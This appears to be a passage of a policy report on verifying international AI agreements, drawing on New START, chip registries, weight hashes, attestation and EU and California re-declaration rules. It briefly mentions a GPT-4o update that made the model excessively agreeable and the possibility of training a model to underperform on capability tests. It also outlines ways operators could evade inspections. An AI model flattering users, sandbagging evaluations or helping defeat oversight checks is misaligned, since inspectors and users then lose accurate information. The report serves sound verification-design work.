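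Inspectors would then run the same two tests as the auditor in the refrigerator warehouse, checking that every listed chip was there and that every chip there was listed. An operator who could not produce a chip might claim to have just shipped it, so sites might have to hold each chip for a minimum time before sending it on. Inspectors could also search rooms that supposedly contained no chips, and compare the building with its declared floor plan to look for hidden rooms.

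To find chips hidden elsewhere, Baker proposes monitoring chip factories and their purchases of materials, using satellites to look for undeclared data centres, and allowing inspections of suspicious sites. By his count, a country would have to get past at least five separate kinds of check to use large numbers of chips at a secret site.

He also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of finding a serious violation. He assumed that such a violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and that the world might have as many as 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed then. On those assumptions, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. The IAEA already examined very roughly 140,000 items a year. The number of checks falls in proportion to the total number of chips, so if there were 25 million,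 about 5,800 checks a year would give the same chance of finding a violation involving 10,000.

Baker says these figures are rough, and he was describing a possibility rather than recommending it. His calculation also assumes that ordinary commercial chips, such as those in gaming computers, offer no easy way around the rules. If large numbers of them could replace specialised chips, inspectors would have many more chips to check and could not limit themselves to data centres. A chip account would not show what anyone was using the chips for. Baker notes that nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent of checking software, so its good record is no evidence that inspectors could check it.

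### Chip registries in later proposals

Several later papers propose a registry of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes an entry for each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, and compares the registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the entry would include the chip's serial number, owners, location and declared use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rates a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible, and estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year.

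*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random checks could keep the registry accurate, because a large training run needs many chips and inspectors would have to find only a few of them out of place. It adds that the registry would show who was last responsible for a missing chip. That gives each company in the supply chain a reason to be careful about its customers. New START did not need to trace responsibility this way, because each missile belonged to one of only two governments.

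Chips are harder to track than missiles. *Toward a Global Regime* acknowledges that factories make millions of them a year, that they are easy to carry and that most have civilian uses, but it still considers the registry feasible. A registry also records a chip's owner but not its user, who may be renting it over the internet from another country.

Chips that companies have already sold are a more serious problem. A registry that recorded chips only as they left the factory would miss all the older ones unless their owners came forward. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they lose track of the hardware, and urges them to look for existing stockpiles now. It also proposes making new chips work only if they can securely confirm their location, and steering small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of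 owning them.

Chips missing from the registry matter more if they can be used alongside new ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers whether a developer could evade controls by spreading one training run over many small sites. This is less efficient, so the run needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to hide from a registry that covers most of them. But developers are getting better at combining different kinds of chips in one run. A developer could declare enough new chips for a run just below a legal threshold, then add older, unregistered ones to exceed it without the regulator knowing.

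All these papers assess proposals, so their feasibility ratings are judgements rather than results from a working registry. The comparison with missiles suggests that a chip registry's first full list would be its weak point, because the registry would start without anything like the START I inspections that preceded New START.

### What an allow-list can do

Inspectors could use a chip registry to learn where to look and model hashes to learn what they should find there. An agreement might combine the two by permitting declared data centres to run only models whose hashes are on an agreed allow-list.

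The argument for tagging weapons applies again at those sites. A single running copy whose hash is not on the list is a violation, so inspectors do not need to know how many copies the country is running. Free copying does not weaken the argument, because a copy of a listed model is also listed, and each extra copy of an unlisted model gives inspectors another chance to find it. However, the list limits only which models a country runs at these sites. To limit the number of copies too, inspectors would have to count them or rely on the number of chips.

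The argument does not work outside the declared sites. If inspectors found a listed model on a server in a rented office, its hash would match that of every lawful copy. The agreement could forbid anyone to run listed models anywhere else, in which case the location would prove the violation, as it does for a missile parked in a forest. But somebody would have to find the server first, and sampling could not help, because inspectors can only sample from a known set and nobody has a list of all the computers on which a copy might be running.

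Suppose a country's declared data centres are running 10,000 model copies, and 100 of them (1 per cent) are copies of unlisted models. If inspectors pick 300 copies at random and compare their hashes with the list, they have, by the earlier formula, about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the 100.

That result assumes that inspectors can draw their sample from all 10,000 copies. If the operator gives them a list of running copies, it can leave out the 100. It would be safer to pick from the registered chips and ask what each one is running. If every copy takes up eight chips, sampling chips instead of copies doesn't change the odds. But if the 100 unlisted models each fit on one chip, they occupy only 100 of about 79,300 chips, and 300 checks have about a 32 per cent chance of finding one.

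It also assumes that the operator cannot change what is running once it knows inspectors are coming. In the hour that New START gave hosts to stop moving missiles, a data centre could replace every unlisted model it was running. Baker suggests that chips could keep a record of their activity that would reveal any tampering with it. Inspectors could then check the records of randomly chosen chips for random past dates, so a last-minute change would not help the operator.

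### How inspectors could learn which weights are running

The example also assumes that inspectors can find out which weights a chip is using. An operator could show them a file with the right hash while its chips ran something else. Inspectors could ask to read the weights directly from the chips, but few companies would give a foreign inspector access to their most valuable asset.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers several ways around this, including certificates produced by the hardware, devices that monitor a data centre's network, and rerunning part of the data centre's work. For reruns, the data centre would record its models' inputs and outputs. Inspectors would choose some entries and run the same inputs through the declared weights on a computer that both sides trusted. If the outputs differed, the data centre might have been using another model. Small differences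 between machines can also change an output, so the method works best if engineers can make the calculation exactly repeatable.

The certificates rely on attestation, in which a protected part of the computer records the weights and settings when the model starts, then signs each answer with a key tied to that record. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this as the equivalent of a hash for a model in use. Anyone could check, without seeing the weights, that a particular configuration had produced an answer. The main limit, which they acknowledge, is that the method does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. In a treaty, that provider might be the country under inspection, especially if it made its own chips. Russia's control over its own missile numbers raised a similar problem, but American inspectors could at least look at the missiles. Attestation on a commercial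 scale would also need hardware and key management that AI companies do not yet have.

Outsiders can try to recognise a model by its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a program that told 42 model versions apart with more than 95 per cent accuracy by asking eight carefully written questions. Such a test might expose a careless substitution, but a provider that recognised the questions could train another model to give the expected answers.

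### Model names that do not identify a model

Outsiders usually know a hosted model only by its name, which identifies it much less exactly than a hash would. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they were using.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether information supplied by the provider can fill this gap. OpenAI's older interface returned a short code with each answer, which the company said identified the system that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names, always using the same account, question and settings. They found between 37 and 223 different codes per name, where a single unchanging system would have produced one. The most common code for each name appeared in less than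 a fifth of its answers. The four names that included a date, which developers generally take to mean a fixed version, had between 37 and 163 codes each.

The results do not show that OpenAI was running hundreds of different models, because the company has not explained exactly what the code covers, and it may change when engineers update the software or move work to other machines. The codes do seem to follow something real. OpenAI had said it was directing users of the undated name GPT-4o to the August 2024 version, and 121 of the 137 codes recorded under the undated name also appeared under that version. But an outsider could not use the name or the code to confirm that a system was the one an auditor had tested.

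Regulators have already faced this problem. In late 2025, reports that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors led the European Commission and a group of American state attorneys general to act. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released as the fix.

A declared hash of the weights would identify which file a company meant, but it would leave out much of what shapes the model's behaviour, such as its standing instructions, the filters that block some answers and the tools it can use. The company could change any of these without changing the weights, and the declared hash would still be correct.

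## When would an updated model have to be declared again?

New START's negotiators had to decide which changes would require a new declaration, as anyone writing rules for AI models must. The treaty let both countries modernise their forces, and each wanted to know when an improved missile counted as a different one.

### New types and variants

According to the U.S. State Department, a missile was a "new type" if it differed from every type its owner had already declared in at least one of these ways:

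- it had a different number of stages;
- any stage used a different kind of propellant;
- the first stage, or the whole missile without its front section, was more than 3 per cent longer or shorter;
- the first stage was more than 3 per cent wider or narrower.

The negotiators chose 3 per cent because inspectors' measurements were only accurate to about that margin, and with a narrower one a careless measurement could have led to an accusation. If a declared first stage is 1.80 metres across, inspectors would accept any measurement within 5.4 centimetres of that, so a stage measuring 1.84 metres would still be the declared type and one measuring 1.86 metres would be a new type.

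Missiles were compared with the declared types, so small changes could add up. If an owner made a missile 2 per cent longer, and later made it another 2 per cent longer, it would be about 4 per cent longer than the declared type and would count as new.

Accuracy and range were not on the list, so a country could fit a much better guidance system and the missile would still count as the same type. The negotiators had picked features that inspectors could measure on an ordinary visit, even though accuracy matters more in war than width.

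An owner could declare missiles with a smaller difference as a "variant" of an existing type. This was optional, but inspectors had to be able to tell a declared variant from other missiles of its type. If the difference was internal, the owner had to add an external one. Each missile kept its unique identifier whatever changes its owner made to it.

The treaty also had a procedure for weapons that its definitions did not cover. If one country thought the other was developing a "new kind" of long-range weapon, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The other country had to try to resolve the question but could deploy the weapon in the meantime.

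### Prototypes

A missile of a new type was a prototype until its owner had launched more than 20 of them or deployed a launcher for them. Prototypes did not count towards the treaty's three limits. The negotiators wanted each country to be able to alter or cancel a new missile before it counted against the country's allowance.

Prototypes were still in the database, each with a unique identifier. The owner had to report when the first one arrived at a declared site, with enough detail for the other side to tell it apart from existing missiles. The owner could not keep prototypes at submarine bases or at the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases. The owner had to report again after the twentieth test flight or 30 days before deployment, whichever came first, giving the missile's weight, dimensions and number of stages. The owner then had to exhibit the missile so that the other side could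 measure it.

If the owner cancelled the missile, it had to report that too, and any remaining prototypes stayed under the treaty until it destroyed them.

Neither the United States nor Russia had any prototypes when they signed New START. Russia's RS-24 had been a prototype under START I, but Russia declared it as an existing type. American observers first got access to it during New START's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

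### Three possible tests for a model

A treaty on AI models would need its own version of the 3 per cent rule. It could require a new declaration whenever the hash changes, the developer has used a certain amount of additional computing for training, or the model's measured abilities have changed.

| Test | What it would miss | What it would over-report |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of hash | New instructions, filters or tools around the same weights | Rounding and small corrections |
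| Training compute | Cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Expensive retraining that changes little |
| Measured capability | Abilities that nobody tested | Chance differences between test runs |

A hash is the easiest to check, but a rule based on it would treat a trivial change like a major one. The codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI suggest how many reports might result from a stricter rule that covered any change to the whole system. They found 489 different codes in 61 days, after removing duplicates between model names. Reporting each one would have meant about 2,900 reports a year for six model names, based on what one account could see. Many of these codes may not reflect any change to the model itself.

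Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers plan it in advance, so a regulator could learn of a new model before it exists. It is only a rough guide to what the model can do, since fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards takes very little compute.

Capability is closest to what governments care about, but it is hard to measure precisely. Suppose a regulator gives the old and new versions of a model separate tests of 200 questions each, and both score about 50 per cent. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of:

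√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

A gap of less than about 10 points could therefore easily be chance. With 2,000 questions each, the margin falls to about 3 points. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers one by one would usually narrow the margin further. However, a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and no number of questions would reveal an ability the test did not cover.

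New START's negotiators chose a feature that both sides could measure over one that mattered more. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement would use compute to decide when a model is new, and record other versions with a changed hash as variants. It would still need a capability test as a backstop, because a change that takes little compute can matter far more than a small change in a missile's size.

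Whichever test a treaty used, it should compare the updated model with the last declared version. If it compared each update only with the previous one, a developer could make large changes in many small steps without ever having to declare the model again.

### The European Union's line

Besides requiring documentation, the AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts as one model. They are not binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

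The Commission acknowledges that developers' methods make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly. The model begins with the large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the same developer later does to it, before or after release, is part of the same model.

This rule requires less of developers than New START would have. If a company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later used the same amount again to improve it, the Commission would still regard it as one model, even if the improved version could do things the original could not. In New START's terms, the company could keep declaring variants indefinitely.

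The developer still has to keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the dangers. The Commission expects more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. These duties resemble the duty under New START to update a missile's technical data, but a company decides when its documentation needs changing.

An update can also trigger a notification, so developers below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should keep counting the compute they use throughout the model's life. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 3 × 10²⁴ after release, the total passes the threshold, and the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that this will happen. It reports the estimate to two significant figures, so a reported 2.3 × 10²⁵ could be anything from 2.25 × 10²⁵ to 2.35 × 10²⁵, about 2 per cent either way.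 The margin may be wider in practice because the Commission accepts approximations where precise figures are not available.

A company can argue that its model is not dangerous even though it is over the threshold. If the Commission agrees, the company must notify it again when any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. This is one of the clearest re-declaration rules in the guidelines, but it applies only to exempt models.

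### When somebody else changes the model

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The European Commission generally presumes that it is when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and says most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. If the second company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

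The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), notes that this test never applies to the original developer. In the earlier example, the developer could double its model's compute without creating a new model, while a customer who added 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would create one. The Commission uses the test to decide who is responsible for a model, which is a sensible aim for a law on companies. But a treaty partner would want to know whether the model had changed, no matter who changed it.

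The new provider's duties normally cover only its own modification. If the model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A third is a very wide margin compared with New START's 3 per cent. Two companies could modify a model one after the other, each using 30 per cent of the original compute, and neither would exceed the threshold. The Commission can still step in, because the third is a presumption and, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission assesses significant change case by case. But it would first have to learn about the modification from some other source.

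### California's "substantially modified"

The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, on 29 September 2025. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

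Unlike the European rule, this one makes the original developer report again after a big enough change. A company that doubled its model's training compute after release would struggle to argue that it had not substantially modified the model. The duty might also cover a change that used little compute but had serious effects, which a compute test would miss.

SB 53 does not put a number on "substantially", however. The developer first decides whether a change qualifies, and the state can dispute that decision only if it knows what changed. Under New START, either side could determine whether a missile was a new type by measuring it.

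Another California law uses similar wording. Since 1 January 2026, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to publish documentation about their training data before each release or "substantial modification". The law covers far more systems than SB 53, including ones released as early as 2022. Like SB 53, it sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification.

Vague wording does have an advantage, because a fixed number in a treaty could become outdated as quickly as AI developers change their methods. Adding the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons treaty's lists took almost 20 months. New START offers a compromise, because its joint commission could create new categories of data without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect either country's substantive rights.

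### How many reports a company would send

The United States and Russia exchanged 1,800 notifications in New START's first year and an average of about 2,000 a year until 2023. Each government therefore sent roughly 1,000 a year.

No AI company publishes how many checkpoints it saves, so these figures describe an invented developer. Each year it does two large pre-training runs, keeping 50 checkpoints from each, and 400 smaller fine-tuning runs, mostly experiments, keeping five from each. It sells six models, updates each one every month, and stores each update in three versions, with the weights rounded to different precisions for different chips. It sends four reports on each new large model: when it plans the run, finishes training, releases the model and withdraws it.

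| What the company reports | Calculation | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every saved checkpoint | 2 × 50 + 400 × 5 | 2,100 |
| Every deployed file | 6 × 12 × 3 | 216 |
| Every deployed version | 6 × 12 | 72 |
| Major versions only | 2 × 4 | 8 |

By this estimate, reporting every checkpoint would take about twice as many messages as a nuclear power sent under New START. The number of messages depends heavily on the number of experiments. With 4,000 fine-tuning runs instead of 400, it would be 20,100. If 5,000 customers also each fine-tuned the company's models four times a year, reporting the results would add another 20,000.

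A program could easily compute each hash and file the report, but reading the reports would be harder. Under New START, each country could make about one inspection for every 55 notifications it received. A regulator with 20 such developers would receive 42,000 checkpoint reports a year, nearly all about experiments that the companies had abandoned.

Reporting every deployed version looks manageable, even if the invented company's figures are several times too low. A regulator would also know which model the public was using, which it cannot reliably learn from names and codes today. But the reports would leave out everything the company had trained but not released. Reporting only major versions would take even less work, but it would bring back the argument about what counts as major.

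### Declaring a history instead of a file

A company could record every checkpoint without sending a message about each one. At the end of each day, it would list the hashes of that day's checkpoints, add the previous day's hash, and compute a single hash of the whole list. It would send the regulator only that hash, however many checkpoints there were. If inspectors later asked for the list from 3 June, they could recompute its hash and compare it with the one sent that day. A mismatch would show that the list had been changed, but the check would not reveal a checkpoint that the company had left out from the start.

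In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed detecting such omissions by having the chips keep a record, rather than relying on the developer's own list. The paper is named after a language model made by the AI company DeepMind.

1. From time to time during training, software built into each chip computes a hash of the weights in its memory and stores it for inspectors to read later.
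2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its checkpoints, data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the developer which run each one came from.
4. To check the answer, they repeat part of that run on a computer they trust and see whether it leads from one checkpoint to the next.

A hash that matched no declared run would be like a missile without a unique identifier. Inspectors could therefore find a secret run by checking a sample of chips, if the run had left a hash on each chip it used.

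This approach makes updates easier to handle, because further training adds entries to the same history and inspectors can trace any version back to its beginning. A treaty would still need a rule on which versions require a safety test or count towards a limit, but a developer could no longer hide a change by calling it minor.

The history is also harder to fake than a single hash, since a false account would have to lead, step by step, to the weights that the chips had recorded. In practice, though, large models are split across many chips, so each chip holds only a fragment. Repeating a calculation on another machine can also give slightly different numbers, and so a different hash. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the weights themselves and accept small differences, within a margin like the one New START allows for measurements. Shavit's scheme would also need chipmakers to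 write software that a chip's owner could not disable, and governments to keep track of the chips.

In a follow-up paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked on proving which data had produced a set of weights. They tested their checks on language models far smaller than today's leading ones, and the checks caught every attack known from earlier research. These results do not show that the checks would work at full scale or against new attacks.

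Later researchers have extended the idea to models in use, using the reruns and hardware certificates described earlier. Neither the European rules nor SB 53 requires chips to keep a log. The EU does ask for a continuous record of each model's development, but the developer writes it.

### Models used inside a company before release

A company may use a new model for months before selling it, for example to write software or help with research. These models are the nearest counterpart to prototype missiles. Prototype missiles pose little danger to the other side until their owner deploys some, so leaving them out of the limits carried little risk. But a model that is already writing a company's code can do damage, or give the company a large advantage, before any customer sees it.

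European law distinguishes between developing a model and placing it on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Yet a developer may have to notify the European Commission before training ends, because it can usually predict whether the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Like New START's first prototype report, this gives early notice of something that may never be deployed. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that intended to keep a model for itself might reasonably conclude that it did not have to report it.

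California deals with internal use more directly. According to Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the safety assessments a company makes before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The transparency report is due only when the company deploys the model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

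A treaty could follow New START and require a short report when a large model first exists, then a full declaration once the company is using it extensively. Choosing the milestone for the full declaration would be difficult. New START's milestone of twenty test launches was a good one because the other country could count them with its own satellites and radars. No outsider can count how often a company's engineers use an unreleased model, so inspectors would need the company's records or logs from its chips.

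Early access would also help with a problem Ristea and Mavroudis describe, in which an auditor tests a model before release and then wants to know whether the public is getting the same one. New START's inspectors could measure a missile at an exhibition and check later ones against those figures. An auditor could similarly check a model's weights against a declared hash, though not the instructions and filters around them. If the company changed the model after the audit, the auditor would have to decide whether the results still applied.

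The rule on cancelled prototypes would be the hardest to apply to AI models, because a company that deletes an abandoned model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy.

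## What would a model declaration contain, and who would see it?

New START's negotiators wrote a standard form for each kind of message, down to the space for a missile's number. There is no agreed form for declaring an AI model, but researchers have drafted treaties that would require declarations, and several governments already collect filings from AI companies.

### What treaty drafts would have states declare

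Most proposals would have states declare their chips, data centres and training runs, and would reach the models themselves only indirectly.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and an international technical body would run it from day to day.

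The register in this draft lists chips. Each country would have 120 days to move into declared sites every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would tell the technical body the chips' location, type and number, how they were connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days, about twice as often as New START required. New START let a country move a missile and report the move within five days, but the draft would require a country to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any of these chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

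Countries would also have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it started, and provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for checkpoints. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For existing models, further training would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models have public weights, so governments cannot stop people using them, but they could prevent large changes to them.

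The reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is low. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach it in about a week. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take less than two minutes. Many ordinary experiments at a large data centre would therefore need signatures from both countries' inspectors. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settled for limiting compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and four colleagues) starts from chips for much the same reasons that Baker gave in 2023, and adds that electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to track it instead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly reviews ten methods for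 detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres rather than unauthorised models.

A treaty could also require declaring only how much computation AI hardware has done. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that whoever holds the hardware report this figure to a national agency and an international office. Later, the hardware itself would send the figure to the international office.

Baker and his colleagues come closest to proposing a declaration of models. Organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips would declare what they own and what they use it for. The declaration of use would include model weights, training code, and the data that went into and came out of the models. Inspectors would need all this because the rules that Baker and his colleagues have in mind concern the models. For example, before widely releasing a new model, developers would have to test whether it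 helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would need the model itself to check that rule, whereas they can check a cap on training by counting chips and operations.

An honest declaration can also reveal a violation. A developer might declare a model that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody noticed. Inspectors would therefore have to check both that the declaration was true and that the model met the rules.

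This scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A single copy of the 800-gigabyte model from the earlier examples, running on eight chips, would not be covered. Baker and his colleagues accept that a leading model might be dangerous even if only a few copies are running.

### Filings that governments already collect

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists what a developer must document about a model, including its architecture, number of weights, release date, training data, training compute and energy use. A model declaration would need most of the same facts. But the developer keeps the document and hands it over only when the Commission's AI Office or a national regulator asks. The main filing developers must make without being asked is the notification for models with systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of those models, while protecting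 trade secrets. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

China's system comes closest to numbering models. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file each service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes each service's name, company and filing number, and companies must show users the number. It reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 105 applications, built on models that had already been through the process, used a simpler local registration. The filing number identifies a service rather than a set of weights, so it does not show which version of a model is answering.

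New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, provides for frontier developers to register with the state. The state's list will show companies rather than models.

A treaty body could not simply merge these lists, because one model might appear once in Europe, several times in China under different products, and not at all in New York, where only its developer would be listed. The Chinese filing system exists largely to control what chatbots tell the public and does not apply to models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military purposes, so neither list would include the models a rival government would most want to know about.

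### A specimen record

The record below is for an invented model, Tern 4, which has 400 billion weights, like the model in the earlier examples. The last column shows one possible secrecy arrangement. "Sealed" means the treaty partner would hold only a hash of the entry until an agreed time.

| Field | Specimen entry | Nearest counterpart | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | A-0417 | Unique identifier on a missile | Treaty partner |
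| Developer and country | Invented company, Country A | Owner and address of a chemical plant | Public |
| Size and type | 400 billion weights; text and images | Type, length and diameter of a missile | Treaty partner |
| Hash of the weights | 64 characters | None | Sealed |
| Parent model | Tern 3, record A-0298 | Missile type to which a variant belongs | Treaty partner |
| Training run | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 H100s at site 12, 4 March to 17 April 2026 | Tonnes made by a chemical plant in a year | Treaty partner |
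| Training data and code | Hash of each | Production records at a chemical plant | Inspectors on site |
| Test results | Passed 11 of 12 agreed tests | Data from missile test flights | Treaty partner |
| Status | Internal use from 2 May, on sale from 20 June | Prototype, non-deployed or deployed | Public once on sale |
| Sites that hold the weights | Sites 12, 15 and 31 | Location of each missile | Sealed |
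| Most copies that could run | 2,500 | Number of deployed missiles at a base | Treaty partner |
| Instructions, filters and tools | Version 6 | None | Inspectors on site |
| Transfers | One copy to a cloud company in Country B | Missile sent to Britain, or a chemical export | Treaty partner |
| Withdrawal | None yet | Notice that a missile has been destroyed | Treaty partner |

Inspectors could test some of these entries against each other, much as they compare a chemical plant's output with its sales. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision usually quoted, so 20,000 of them could do at most about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 44 days. The declared 3.0 × 10²⁵ is 40 per cent of that, which is plausible, since Scher and colleagues treat 50 per cent as realistic but optimistic. If the company had instead declared 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold, that would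 be only 12 per cent of the maximum, and inspectors would ask what the chips had been doing the rest of the time.

Other entries would be much harder to check. Inspectors could find the weights at sites 12, 15 and 31 and still not know whether there was a copy at a fourth site, and the company could report that it had withdrawn the model while keeping a copy. The entry for instructions, filters and tools might be out of date within days.

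New START had the United States and Russia exchange the data that missiles transmit during test flights. Each country provided data on the same number of launches, up to five a year, which the U.S. State Department calls a parity basis. They discussed the number annually. An AI treaty could similarly have each country share test results for an equal number of models, so that neither gave away much more than it received.

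### Records that fill themselves in

A developer that completes its own record can leave things out. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that both trains the model and writes the record. The record is called an AI bill of materials, after the lists of parts that manufacturers keep.

A user uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings to a platform. The platform trains the model in a closed environment, records the settings and software, and computes hashes of the data, the finished model and its scores. It then signs the record, so that anyone with the platform's public key can detect a later change to the record or the files. In tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file and barely slowed training.

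It does this by preventing users from running their own code, which they could use to falsify the record. So far it handles only simple tasks, such as sorting images into categories. Leading developers would be reluctant to train models without their own code, since much of their advantage lies in it. Everyone also has to trust the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back the platform, which might work within one country. Neither side in a treaty would accept the other's agency in that role, so the two would have to build and run the platform together.

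They also report that industry's competing formats for these records do not always work together, so a treaty would have to settle on one.

### Who could see the data in earlier treaties

The United States and Russia showed each other the entire New START database, but the treaty's secrecy rules limited what anyone else could see. According to the U.S. State Department, neither country could publish the unique identifiers, geographic coordinates or site diagrams it had received unless both agreed in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Publishing any other data about the other side also required agreement, except for three totals that matched the treaty's three limits. Each country could publish information about its own weapons. The public therefore knew that Russia had declared 1,549 warheads but not which missiles carried them.

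An AI treaty could also make totals public, such as the number of declared models and registered chips in each country. Legislators and independent researchers could then track these totals without learning where the models or chips were.

Confidentiality is harder to protect under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its declarations contain the business secrets of private companies and go to the OPCW, which has 193 members. The convention's Confidentiality Annex treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so. OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Inspectors must remove as little confidential information from a plant as possible. The OPCW must, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. A special commission settles disputes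 about leaks. Members still receive each other's declarations so that they can judge whether others are complying.

AI companies would need at least this much protection. A chemical declaration shows how many tonnes a plant made. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors all of a developer's code and data, which is in effect the recipe for the model. It would limit the risk of leaks by requiring all access to be supervised and logged and by forbidding inspectors to take storage devices away, but the technical body would still share information about declared runs with both the American and Chinese governments.

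Baker and his colleagues propose a way for inspectors to test a model without seeing its weights, using a feature of some chips called Confidential Computing. The developer encrypts the weights, the inspectors encrypt their test questions, and both sides approve a program that may decrypt the weights and questions. The chip runs only that program and signs the result. The inspectors learn whether the model passed without revealing their questions to the developer.

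A thousand pass-or-fail results carry only a thousand bits of information, while the 800-gigabyte model contains 6.4 trillion, so nobody could steal the weights this way. Smaller secrets are less safe, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one training setting from a million possibilities. The developer would therefore have to make sure the program let inspectors question the model without reading its weights or settings.

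The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a confidential test of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and his colleagues expect that determined attackers could defeat today's versions. Vandendriessche and colleagues point to repeated weaknesses in two of Intel's secure-computing products. A government with physical possession of the chips would have the best chance of breaking them.

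### Sealing a declaration until later

A state might be willing to declare everything eventually, but not before it trusts its partner. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) uses the example of North Korea, which would have to list its nuclear sites before it knew whether a disarmament deal would last. The paper proposes that a state commit to a complete declaration at the start and reveal it in stages as diplomacy advances.

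Hashes make this possible. One common arrangement works as follows:

1. The state writes a record for each item and adds a long random number to it.
2. It computes the hash of each record.
3. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It gives that one to its partner.
4. When it later reveals a record, it hands over the record, the random number and the few other hashes that the partner needs to recompute the final one.

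If the result matches, the record was in the declaration from the beginning. Proving that any one record was in a declaration of a million would take only about 20 extra hashes.

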